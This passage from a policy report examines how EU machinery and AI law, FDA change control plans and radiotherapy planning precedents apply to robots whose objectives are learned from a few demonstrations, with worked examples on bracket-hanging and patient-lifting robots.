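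The table applies this definition to several tasks that the factory might teach with ten demonstrations.

| New task | Effect on safety | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Packing a different soap | No new hazard | No |
| Hanging brackets, which the manufacturer planned for | Its risk assessment already covers sharp edges | No |
| Hanging brackets, which it did not foresee, where a simple fence is enough | New hazard, but no change to the safety control system | No |
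| Hanging brackets, which it did not foresee, where a new scanner has to trigger the stop | New hazard, and the safety control system changes | Yes |
| Lifting heavy castings, which it did not foresee, where the base needs reinforcing | The robot could tip over | Yes |

In the last two cases the factory becomes the manufacturer of the modified machine. It has to assess the risks again, go through the conformity procedure, and declare on its own responsibility that the machine complies. It doesn't have to retest other machines in the same production line if the change doesn't affect them.

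In the third case the brackets could cut someone, yet the original company remains the manufacturer, and the Machinery Regulation doesn't require the factory to do a new conformity assessment. EU law on workplace safety still requires employers to assess the risks to their workers. The factory would also need some risk assessment to work out which row of the table applies.

Such an assessment is difficult when the objective comes from ten demonstrations. Suppose the rack was empty at the start of every demonstration. Once it is half full, the reward might favour swinging each bracket out over the walkway to reach a free hook. Someone who has seen only the demonstrations would conclude that a fence is enough, and the factory would wrongly treat the change as minor. The factory should test the taught task in varied conditions before deciding whether the modification is substantial.

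A manufacturer can reduce the number of substantial modifications by foreseeing more changes. Under the preamble, the risk assessment should address software updates and developments foreseen at the time of sale, but the Regulation doesn't specify how detailed this foresight must be. A claim to have foreseen every possible lesson simply by selling a teachable robot is hard to reconcile with the duty to assess the hazards of the robot's intended evolution, since nobody can assess the hazards of unspecified tasks. The manufacturer could more easily defend a narrower plan, such as one that permits any object under 5 kg with no sharp edges, handled with the supplied gripper below a stated speed.

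The factory may also have been the manufacturer from the start. It was if it combined the arm, gripper and conveyor into a machine for its own use, and it may have been if it bought an arm that couldn't perform any specific application. The European Union calls such an arm *partly completed machinery*, and whoever turns it into a working machine becomes that machine's manufacturer. By contrast, a machine that lacks only the software for an application its manufacturer foresaw already counts as complete. A general-purpose robot that customers are supposed to teach could arguably fit either description, depending on how clearly its maker has defined the applications.

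A non-professional who substantially modifies their own machine for their own use does not become its manufacturer. In the study that Moorman and colleagues planned, both relatives and professional carers would teach the same robot arms. In a real home, a daughter who taught her own robot to help her father out of a chair would be exempt from the manufacturer's obligations, even if the change was substantial, while a care company whose staff taught its robot the same task would not. The father faces the same risk either way, but in the daughter's case nobody has to carry out a new conformity assessment.

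The United States has no equivalent law requiring the maker of a workplace robot to go through a conformity procedure before selling it. Employers have a general legal duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, and the detailed requirements for robots are in voluntary standards. An American factory that taught its robot to hang brackets would therefore be responsible mainly as an employer, whether or not European law would count the change as substantial.

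### What the AI Act covers

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for *high-risk* systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk if product law requires an outside assessment and the system is either a safety component or the product itself. The bracket robot with a conventional scanner and stop needs no outside assessment, so its learned objective isn't high-risk, however badly the robot might behave. A hospital robot's objective could be high-risk if medical-device law requires assessment by a notified body.

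*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended both laws in July 2026, changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. AI that serves only non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger people.

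This definition can include a task objective. The patient-lifting robot's reward is meant to get patients into wheelchairs, but a bad reward could injure them. If the robot learned too small a penalty on pressure and lifts patients roughly, a regulator could reasonably say it has failed, because the hospital bought it to lift them gently. The regulator could say so even if the maker objects that the robot does exactly what its reward favours and so isn't malfunctioning.

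The amendments also moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, so most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. It must do so through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers the main law gives it. Medical devices did not move, so high-risk AI in a hospital robot remains directly under the AI Act.

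| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, such as biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for products such as medical devices, and the latest date for the new machinery requirements |

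The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Between January 2027 and August 2028, a maker could therefore sell a machine with a learned safety function after a notified body has assessed it under the Machinery Regulation, without having to meet the AI Act's detailed rules on data.

A maker that sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules apply can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For a hospital robot, someone will have to decide whether relearning the reward counts as a significant change. It probably should if relearning can alter how hard the robot grips a patient.

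### Are ten demonstrations representative?

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the training data for a high-risk system to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. It sets no minimum number of examples, so ten demonstrations could be enough for a narrow purpose.

Suppose one patient in 20 has a stiff hip that changes how a nurse should lift. A random sample of ten patients has a 60% chance of including none with this condition (0.95¹⁰). The maker would need to sample 59 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one. It could instead seek out a patient with a stiff hip, or record nurses lifting a mannequin with a stiffened joint. For a small dataset, choosing cases deliberately is far more efficient than collecting more at random, but the maker has to know which differences between patients matter.

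Article 10 also requires developers to state what they assume the data measure and to identify gaps in the data. A maker that uses inverse reinforcement learning would have to say, for example, that it takes slow lifting as a sign of concern for comfort. An assessor could then ask whether the nurse lifted slowly because of a sore shoulder. On the ward with the oxygen hose, the maker should report the lack of any demonstration from the doorway as a gap.

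The meaning of "free of errors" is less clear for demonstrations. The nurse's hurried lift on a busy night may be an error, or it may show how nurses reasonably trade comfort for time. If the maker deletes every lift it dislikes, the nurse will look more consistent in the remaining recordings than in practice. A Bayesian bound on policy loss could then be too low.

Article 9 requires the maker to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand. Value at risk could be one such metric if the maker also justifies its model of the expert and its prior. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the maker must declare in the instructions. Because the maker has no true reward to compare the learned one against, it would need a substitute measure of accuracy, such as how often the robot's ranking of lifts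 agrees with the rankings of nurses who took no part in the training.

These duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. They fit a robot trained at the factory better than one taught by a hospital. The Act makes professional users responsible for the *input data* they control, meaning the data a system uses to produce an output. Demonstrations that alter the reward are training data, so a nurse who teaches the robot a new lift doesn't clearly fall under that rule.

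Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determines them in advance and describes them in the documentation for the first assessment. For example, a provider might specify that retraining may set the penalty on pressure anywhere from 0.35 to 0.5, and that the force on a mannequin's neck must stay below a stated limit in a fixed set of trials. An update that lowers the penalty to 0.2 would be outside this plan and could require a new assessment. The American change plans for medical devices work similarly.

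The Commission does not have to carry Article 43 over to machinery. The provisions it must carry over cover risk management, data, accuracy, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Machinery makers will still have the exception for changes that they foresaw or planned, but it doesn't require them to define those changes as precisely as Article 43 does. The Commission could close part of this gap by requiring the machine's documentation to describe planned learning.

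### Standards and the overlap between the two laws

A manufacturer that follows a *harmonised standard*, a European standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, can presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's draft minutes of an April meeting, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), about 800 harmonised standards existed under the old directive. Reviewers were checking about 670 for use under the new Regulation, and the Commission planned to add restrictions where a standard doesn't cover new requirements such as those on AI. It had not yet published its first decision listing standards under the Regulation.

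EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an August article from a French occupational-risk organisation, reported that no harmonised standard for AI was yet available under the Machinery Regulation. Until one is, makers of high-risk machinery can rely on harmonised standards for the AI Act, but delays in writing those were one of the EU's reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. A self-evolving system that performs a safety function would still need a notified body even if the standards were complete.

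Participants in the April meeting worried about how little of the new Regulation existing standards cover, especially on AI and cybersecurity. They wanted faster progress, and proposed adopting the most restrictive option when the standards bodies and the Commission's consultants disagreed. This would give makers certainty sooner, but would place more restrictions on the standards they can use. On cybersecurity, where the Regulation overlaps with another new law, many position papers called for a delay. The Commission did not foresee one, and a manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a "Plan B".

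EUROGIP examines the overlap between the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act in terms of worker safety. Its example is a vision system that detects people near a machine. Without the 2026 amendments, its maker might have faced one conformity assessment for the AI component and another for the complete machine. EUROGIP says the legislators meant to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but that the result will depend on the Commission's delegated acts.

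Those acts will matter most for learned safety functions. They cover only high-risk AI, and the bracket robot's objective isn't high-risk as long as conventional devices protect people and no outside assessment is required. The manufacturer will still have to decide how to show that the robot learned an acceptable way to hang brackets from ten demonstrations.

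## How do medical-device regulators handle algorithms that change after approval?

The AI Act lets the provider of a high-risk system describe some later changes in advance so that they don't require a new assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already allows something similar for some medical devices. A maker can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its device, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can later make the listed changes without a new submission. Such a plan might let the maker of a patient-lifting robot relearn its objective every year. But the plan has to set out the changes and their pass marks beforehand, and a slightly different reward can change what the robot does in many situations at once.

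### Locked and adaptive algorithms

New devices reach the American market by three main routes. In a *510(k)* submission, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. A *De Novo* request is for a device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. High-risk devices generally need *premarket approval*, which requires the maker to show that the device is safe and effective. A robot that lifts patients by itself might not have a predicate. Agler (2026), an FDA official, warned in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* that adding autonomy can move a device from the moderate-risk class to premarket approval.

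All three routes suit a product that stays the same, because a maker generally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This causes little trouble with a *locked* algorithm, which always gives the same output for the same input. An *adaptive* algorithm keeps learning from new data, so its maker might need a new submission every few weeks. In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper that proposed change plans as a solution.

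Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022, as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If a change is consistent with a plan that the FDA has approved or cleared, the maker doesn't need a new 510(k) or a supplement to its premarket approval. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), gives the details. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the reissued version has the same three-part plan.

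The guidance isn't binding, and a maker can propose another approach, but the maker must follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it. The FDA says that departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the agency can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction. Ballard Spahr (2025), another law firm, says that a maker will need a new submission if a change isn't in the plan or can't meet the plan's criteria.

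Healthcare Dive reported that the FDA had authorised these plans for devices on all three routes, and most of the submissions with plans that the FDA had reviewed by December 2024 were for devices that use machine learning. Proposing a plan carries little risk for the maker, who can withdraw it and still get the device authorised if the FDA finds faults in the plan that the maker can't resolve.

### The three parts of a plan

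A plan starts with a *description of modifications*. The FDA recommends that it list a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate. Suitable changes include improving accuracy by retraining on more data of the same kind, supporting a new make of scanner, and using the device in a subgroup of the patients it already covers. The device's intended use must stay the same. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every device will receive the same version.

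The *modification protocol* describes how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It covers data, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from several sites. The maker chooses its measurements, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. If the software controls hardware, the tests must also cover the change's effect on the hardware. If an update fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, it records the failure and doesn't release the update.

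The protocol also describes how the maker will collect, store and retain new data. A plan for a learned reward should therefore preserve the demonstrations, which the record-keeping rules in the EU's Machinery Regulation may not require.

The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change alone, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. The robot's maker might plan both to relearn the reward and to support a new force sensor. Each change could be safe alone, but a sensor that reads slightly low would make every lift seem gentler than it is, which could bias the next round of learning.

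The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version it replaces, to guard against gradual decline. Suppose each update were compared only with the previous version and could lower the robot's success rate by one percentage point. After five updates, a robot that started at 98% could be down to 93% without failing a test.

The FDA does not intend to review planned changes again when the maker next submits the device, although it will want a summary of them. Its judgement of the original plan therefore has to be sound for every version the plan permits.

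### A plan for relearning a reward

Suppose the FDA has authorised a patient-lifting robot whose reward has two features, progress towards the wheelchair and pressure on the patient's back. Pressure has a penalty weight of 0.4, and the maker wants to relearn the weights every year from new demonstrations. The table outlines a possible plan using invented numbers.

| Part of the plan | Entry for the robot |
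|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Relearn the two weights once a year, keeping the penalty on pressure between 0.35 and 0.5. Leave the features, force limits, protective stop and intended patients unchanged. |
| Protocol: data | Record nurses lifting at least 60 patients at three hospitals, including some patients with stiff hips. Keep recordings from two other hospitals for testing. |
| Protocol: retraining | Use the same learning software and the same model of the expert, then compute a new policy. |
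| Protocol: performance evaluation | Complete 300 lifts of a mannequin without exceeding the limit on neck force. Have nurses who took no part in training compare the lifts with those of the original and latest versions. |
| Protocol: update procedures | Tell hospitals how the lifts will differ, monitor injuries, and restore the previous version if injuries exceed a stated rate. |
| Impact assessment | Explain how a higher penalty affects the length of a lift, and what this means for patients who can't breathe lying flat. |

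The 300 lifts would take about 50 hours at one every ten minutes, which is practical once a year. If none exceeds the limit, the maker can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of lifts like those in the test would exceed it. This result is much too weak to show that serious injuries are rare, so the plan also relies on the force limits and protective stop, which it leaves unchanged.

The plan includes nurses' opinions because the FDA expects a *reference standard*, the best available way to establish the right answer. Software that looks for tumours can be checked against biopsies, but no laboratory test shows whether a lift struck the right balance between speed and comfort. Experienced nurses may disagree, so the maker would have to decide beforehand how many to ask and what to do if they are divided.

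### When a permitted change alters every lift

The limits on the penalty don't guarantee similar behaviour, even though they look strict. In the earlier example, the robot could choose between a quick lift, with 5 units of progress and 4 of pressure, and a slow one, with 4 units of progress and 1 of pressure. Suppose it can also lift in stages, pausing to let the patient settle, which gives 3.4 units of progress and 0.2 of pressure. The table shows the value of each lift across the range of penalties that the plan permits.

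| Penalty on pressure | Quick lift | Slow lift | Lift in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.85 | 2.25 | 2.14 |
| 0.40 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.96 |
| 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.75 | 1.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.60 |

At 0.40 the robot lifts slowly. An update to 0.45 is well within the plan, but it makes the robot lift every patient in stages. The new lift is gentler, so it would probably pass the neck-force test. It also keeps patients in the air longer, and none of the pass marks limits that time.

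With only two weights, the maker can solve this problem by calculating every kind of lift that becomes the best choice somewhere between 0.35 and 0.5, and testing them all before it applies to the FDA. In this example there are two such lifts, the slow lift and the lift in stages. The FDA says that more comprehensive testing can potentially support a broader set of changes, and this would be a good case for it.

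Alternatively, the maker could narrow the range. If the penalty has to stay between 0.35 and 0.42, the robot always lifts slowly, so relearning the reward doesn't change its behaviour, at least for these three lifts. But a maker relearns a reward because it wants the robot to behave differently, so a useful plan has to permit some new behaviour and show that it is acceptable.

This is much harder when the reward is a neural network with millions of weights, because a range for each weight would mean little. The maker could instead limit the STARC distance between the old and new rewards, which would also limit how badly the new robot could do by the old reward's standard. The old reward is a clear reference point because the FDA has already authorised it. But if the old reward was wrong, correcting it might require a larger change than the plan allows.

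Retrained software for reading X-rays is easier to check than a retrained robot that lifts patients. Defenders of change plans can fairly compare the two, because retraining can have widespread effects on both. The X-ray software may also get different cases wrong, and the FDA authorises plans for retraining. But its maker can run the new version on thousands of stored images with known diagnoses in an afternoon. Stored recordings of lifts are less useful for testing a robot, because a new policy moves the patient differently and so creates situations that aren't in the recordings. The robot's maker has to carry out new lifts, at least in simulation.

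A maker could also get an unacceptable update through by testing many candidates. If each unacceptable candidate has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the maker tests ten independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The plan should therefore limit the number of candidates or require fresh trials of the one the maker selects. The FDA allows a maker to repeat a failed test if an analysis shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a broken mannequin. The maker should have to document that analysis before it sees the second result.

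### Teaching on the ward

Change plans can in principle cover learning at the customer's site. The FDA distinguishes *global* changes, which every device receives, from *local* changes, which depend on a particular clinic or patient. The maker has to describe which local conditions justify a local change. The FDA will also consider plans in which software makes changes automatically, and suggests that makers set clear limits on these updates. This approach is more permissive than the example scheme in TR 5469, which has no level for a safety-relevant reward that changes while the machine is in use.

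A hospital with unusually high beds might use a local plan to adjust the robot's weights within a stated range. But if a nurse taught the robot to pick patients up from the floor, the task would probably fall outside the robot's intended use, and no plan can authorise a task outside that use.

Even a permitted change must be tested, and the maker must implement the plan under its own quality system. A nurse's demonstrations therefore can't take effect at the end of the shift unless the plan includes an automatic test that the robot can run by itself. It is more realistic for the robot to send the demonstrations to the maker, which relearns the reward, runs the trials and returns an update. This adapts the robot to the hospital's ward, but with a delay.

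The usual advice about test data is also hard to apply to local changes. Staff need to know whether the new reward works on their own ward, and data from other hospitals can only show that it works elsewhere. Data from the same ward are more relevant, but if a nurse gives ten demonstrations, the maker might have only three left for testing.

### Canada, the United Kingdom and Japan

Other countries have adopted or planned similar arrangements. In October 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the United Kingdom's medicines and devices regulator published five shared principles for change plans, under which a plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and written with the device's whole life in mind.

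Health Canada's 2025 guidance on machine-learning devices lets makers include a change plan, with much the same contents as an American one, in a licence application. The British government said in 2022 that it intended to introduce such plans as part of a wider reform of its device rules.

Japan acted earlier than either. A 2019 amendment to its law on drugs and devices created a scheme, in force since September 2020, in which the regulator confirms a maker's plan for improving an approved device. The maker can then notify the regulator of a change that follows the plan instead of applying for approval. All these schemes require the maker to describe the change beforehand, so a relearned reward would raise much the same difficulty in each country.

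### How autonomous are today's surgical robots?

The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Few of them make many decisions on their own. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, a 2024 systematic review, Lee and colleagues found 49 surgical robots that the agency had cleared between 2015 and 2023. They rated the robots on a scale from Level 1, where the robot assists a surgeon who stays in control, to Level 5, full autonomy. They put 86% at Level 1. Only 6% reached Level 3, where a robot can propose a plan and carry it out with the surgeon's approval. The FDA recognised just two of the 49 as having machine-learning functions, although more makers advertised them.

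Agler gives a more recent example, the Maestro system, which uses machine learning to recognise surgical instruments in a camera's view and moves the camera by itself to keep a chosen instrument in the centre. A mistake would usually leave the surgeon with a poor view and time to correct it. SRT-H, which clipped and cut tissue by itself in trials on pig organs, would be a much larger step.

Agler lists several risks of autonomy, starting with errors the machine carries out before anyone can stop it. Clinicians may also trust the machine over their own judgement, or lose track of the patient's condition because they have less to do. These risks complicate the common argument that a human supervisor makes a learned objective safe. For example, a nurse who has watched a robot complete 2,000 lifts safely may react slowly the first time one goes wrong.

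In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what makers of surgical robots should submit. The 50-page draft covers stability, control delays, instrument position and motion, software, clinical data and training, among other subjects (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). These requirements mostly concern whether a robot moves as commanded. Industry and patient groups asked for changes, including limits on the cybersecurity requirements and answers to questions about animal tests and simulation (RAPS, *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*).

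The FDA dealt with autonomy separately, at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December titled *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026). The agency said the workshop was meant to help it understand users' experience and to exchange ideas that could help it weigh benefits and risks. It is still gathering views on how to evaluate autonomous robots and hasn't yet said what evidence it would expect for a learned objective.

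*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, include final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives, final guidance on surgical robots and a first draft of guidance on generative AI. The table shows the status of each document and event.

| Document or event | Date | Status |
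|---|---|---|
| Section 515C | December 2022 | Binding law |
| Guidance on change plans | December 2024, reissued August 2025 | Final, but not binding |
| Guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives | January 2025 | Draft |
| Paper on generative AI | August 2026 | Discussion only |
| Guidance on surgical robots | September 2026 | Draft |
| Workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots | December 2026 | Discussion only |

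### Testing a machine like a clinician

Change plans are based on the assumption that a maker can test a device thoroughly against fixed criteria. The FDA questioned this assumption for one kind of AI in August 2026, when it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the agency's concern that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing of a representative sample. The paper is about systems that generate content such as text or images, so it does not obviously cover a robot that only infers a reward from demonstrations. But the FDA's concern is relevant to any machine that could face more situations than anyone can test.

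The paper proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The scale of independence runs from giving general information, through directing someone's action, to acting under supervision and acting alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by a consultancy that helps makers obtain authorisation, gives some of the FDA's examples. Among software that acts alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection has a lower risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. On these scales, a robot that lifts frail patients without supervision would be close to the highest risk.

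The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to evaluation, inspired by the way health systems train and license clinicians. Examiners test a sample of a nurse's knowledge and skills, rather than every case the nurse might meet, and supervisors then watch the nurse at work. The FDA would similarly combine standard tests with *clinical confirmation*, which could range from a study of past cases to a prospective trial. The maker would have to test the complete device that people will use, not just the AI model inside it. According to Innolitics, the standard tests would cover ten areas, including whether software that carries out tasks stays within its limits, detects errors in its tools, and waits for a person before doing something irreversible.

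One form of clinical confirmation, *shadow deployment*, would suit a patient-lifting robot. The device runs during real care, but its output affects nobody. While a nurse lifts a patient, the robot could calculate what it would have done, and the maker could compare that with what the nurse did. This is safer than letting the robot lift, but it tests the robot only in situations that the nurse gets into. If the robot would have let the patient slip in the first second, the maker can't learn from shadow deployment how it would have handled the slip.

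The comparison with clinicians is also weaker than it looks. A licensing exam is useful because long experience shows that people who pass it can usually handle related problems. Robots can fail in ways their test results don't predict, as the simulated feeding robot did when it carried the spoon behind a person's head. A competency test for robots would need its own evidence that passing predicts good performance on the ward.

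Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, raises the more basic objection that the FDA's paper does not discuss how makers should write *design inputs* for generative AI. Design inputs are the statement of what the device has to do, and makers should derive their acceptance criteria from them. Lenz says the question of how to write them should arguably come before risk and assessment. The maker of the patient-lifting robot has the same problem with its learned reward.

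### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

The most consequential proposal in the FDA's paper is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), monitoring could include repeating standard tests periodically, having clinicians review samples of the device's work, and watching for declining performance. Change plans could govern some updates.

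Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients would benefit from cheaper authorisation, strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study before sale examines one version in one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody could have predicted. It also says the cost of studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. The point about unpredicted failures is still sound, since a few hundred trial lifts would probably miss a rare fault.

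Others doubt that the monitoring would be good enough. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the FDA's attention to it but told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose and that vendors don't always keep their products working well. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it, and that some of the new controls may require new legal powers, a question the FDA deliberately left open.

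The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The agency has little experience to help it settle the disagreement. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of the more than 1,500 AI devices the FDA has authorised uses generative AI. Innolitics counts one, a tool from UpDoc, but describes it as a conversational system with a fixed protocol inside. If that is right, UpDoc took the same approach as robot makers who put a fixed safety layer around a learned policy.

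The value of monitoring a learned reward depends on how many robots share it. Suppose an update raises the injury rate from one in 10,000 lifts to one in 1,000. If 200 robots each perform 20 lifts a day, injuries rise from about two every five days to four a day, and the maker should notice quickly. But if reports take a week to arrive, about 28 patients will be hurt in the meantime. Releasing the update to ten robots first would reduce that to one or two, but the maker would need longer to be sure that the rate had changed.

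A robot that has learned its own reward on one ward is much harder to monitor. At 20 lifts a day and the higher injury rate, it would take 50 days on average to cause its first injury. That injury would be weak evidence that the rate had risen, because even at the old rate there is about a 10% chance of at least one injury in 1,000 lifts. The maker can't easily combine the robot's record with those of other robots, since each has a different objective. The case for accepting less evidence before sale is stronger for an update that every robot receives than for what one robot is taught at one bedside.

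## What does radiotherapy planning show about approving objectives learned from past cases?

For more than ten years, hospitals have been able to buy radiotherapy planning software that learns objectives from a few dozen of their own past cases. The software plans how beams of radiation will destroy a tumour, and it is the closest working precedent for a machine with a learned objective. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route, and there is less published evidence than a robot maker might expect. But the software only proposes a treatment, and a clinician must approve each proposal before the patient receives any radiation.

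### Weighing the tumour against the organs

A radiotherapy machine sends beams through the body from several directions so that they overlap in the tumour. Software varies the intensity across each beam to keep the dose high in the tumour and low elsewhere, but some healthy tissue always receives radiation. For example, the bladder and the rectum lie beside the prostate, and lowering the dose to one can raise the dose to the other.

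The software settles such conflicts by minimising a weighted sum of penalties:

total penalty = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …

Here x lists the beam intensities. Each f measures one kind of shortcoming, such as dose to the rectum above a chosen threshold, and each w is a weight that sets how much that shortcoming matters. The patient-lifting robot's reward has the same form, apart from the sign. A plan may have dozens of competing objectives. According to *Inverse Optimization* (2021), a review of the field, planners traditionally choose the weights by hand, run the optimiser, examine the plan and try again if necessary.

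Planners examine a plan partly by looking at its *dose-volume histograms*. Each histogram is a curve that shows how much of one organ receives at least a given dose. For example, a point on the curve might show that 20% of the rectum receives 50 gray or more (the gray is the unit of absorbed radiation).

### Learning what is achievable

A planner working by hand often can't tell when to stop. If 30% of the rectum receives 50 gray, another hour of adjustment might lower that percentage, or the patient's anatomy might make that impossible. *Knowledge-based planning* uses data from earlier patients to estimate what is achievable.

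The best-known commercial version is RapidPlan, part of Varian's Eclipse planning system. *Dosimetry and efficiency comparison of knowledge-based and manual planning* describes how RapidPlan extracts the anatomy and doses from a library of plans that clinicians accepted, and fits a statistical model to them. For a new patient, the model predicts a range of achievable dose-volume histograms, and RapidPlan turns the prediction into objectives for the optimiser.

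Suppose that in a clinic's past plans, 35% of the rectum received at least 50 gray when it was 2 mm from the treated area, and 20% when it was 10 mm away (invented figures). For a patient with a gap of 6 mm, the model might predict about 28%. A planner whose first attempt exposes 40% of the rectum to that dose then knows a better plan probably exists.

RapidPlan predicts doses from past plans without inferring why planners accepted those doses. In that respect it resembles imitation learning more than inverse reinforcement learning, although it copies the doses and leaves the optimiser to find the beam intensities. If a clinic's planners always accepted an unnecessarily high dose to the bladder, the model would predict the same dose for the next patient.

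People also still set some of the trade-offs. In *Reducing variability among treatment machines using knowledge‐based planning*, the researchers trained RapidPlan models for three cancers, then adjusted the positions and priorities of the objectives by trial and error on five sample patients. The final objectives were partly learned and partly written by hand.

### Recovering an expert's weights

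*Inverse optimisation* is closer to what the patient-lifting robot does. It starts from a plan that an expert accepted and searches for the weights that would make that plan the best choice. Chan and colleagues (2014) showed that the method could find suitable weights from past, clinically approved treatments of prostate cancer.

For example, suppose three plans treat the tumour equally well.

| Plan | Penalty for the rectum | Penalty for the bladder |
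|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 2 |

Let w be the weight on the rectum and 1 − w the weight on the bladder. Plan B has the lowest total when w is between 1/3 and 2/3, so if a physician chose B, the software can infer only that w lies in that range.

Real plans may not be exactly optimal under any weights. Suppose the physician approved a plan with penalties of 5 and 4, which is worse than B for the rectum and no better for the bladder. *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* (2017) finds weights that reproduce historical prostate plans like this as closely as possible. One common measure of closeness is the gap between the approved plan's total and the best available total. In the example, the gap is smallest when w is 1/3, the lowest weight on the rectum at which B is still a best choice. The software therefore infers from a flaw in the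 rectum dose that the physician cared less about the rectum.

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity and difficulty with mistakes, but it deals with a sequence of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next, and with outcomes that depend on chance. A radiotherapy plan is a single decision, and physics determines the planned dose quite precisely. The software therefore doesn't need the assumptions about discounting and outcome probabilities that learned rewards are so sensitive to.

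*Inverse Optimization* (2015) adds a measure of how well the inferred weights explain a plan, similar to R² in regression. The researchers used it on a plan from the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto to see which objectives contributed most to re-creating the plan. A certifier could use a similar measure for a robot, because a poor fit suggests that the list of features is missing something the expert cared about. A good fit is weaker evidence, because adding to the list never makes the fit worse.

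Accepted plans may also be poor examples. *Expert-Guided Inverse Optimization for Convex Constraint Inference* (2022) points out that earlier studies used accepted plans whether or not the plans met clinical guidelines. Physicians may sometimes have had good reasons to exceed a limit, but the software learns from those plans without being given the reasons.

Researchers have begun to combine the two approaches. *Gamma knife knowledge‐based planning with isocenter selection*, a 2026 study, covers a machine that focuses many small beams on targets in the brain. The researchers first predict a dose distribution for the new patient, then use inverse optimisation to find weights that would produce it. Any errors in the prediction carry over into the weights. The researchers had to use an approximate method, partly because the predictions were noisy.

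### How many past plans are enough?

Varian's RapidPlan software requires at least 20 plans to train a model, but meeting this minimum does not guarantee performance. The survey *Knowledge‐based radiation treatment planning* cites studies in which 25 to 30 plans produced clinically acceptable results for prostate cancer and head and neck cancers. In another study it cites, about 30 plans were enough to predict dose-volume levels with a relative error below 3%.

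These numbers are far smaller than the million demonstrations that some worst-case bounds require, partly because each model covers a narrow group of patients who need similar treatment. RapidPlan also has to predict only a few curves, and a planner can see and correct a poor result, so nobody needs a proof that holds for every possible expert.

The number of past cases needed varies even between neighbouring organs. *Implementation, Dosimetric Assessment, and Treatment Validation of Knowledge-Based Planning (KBP) Models* cites a study that needed 20 cases to predict the dose to the rectum accurately and 75 for the bladder. The total number of plans can also overstate how many are useful for a given organ. In the study of knowledge-based and manual planning, which covered treatment of the brain and spine, the lens of the right eye was too small to evaluate in three of the 20 plans, so the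 researchers added three more. A robot might similarly be given 20 demonstrations of which only five provide any information about a stiff hip.

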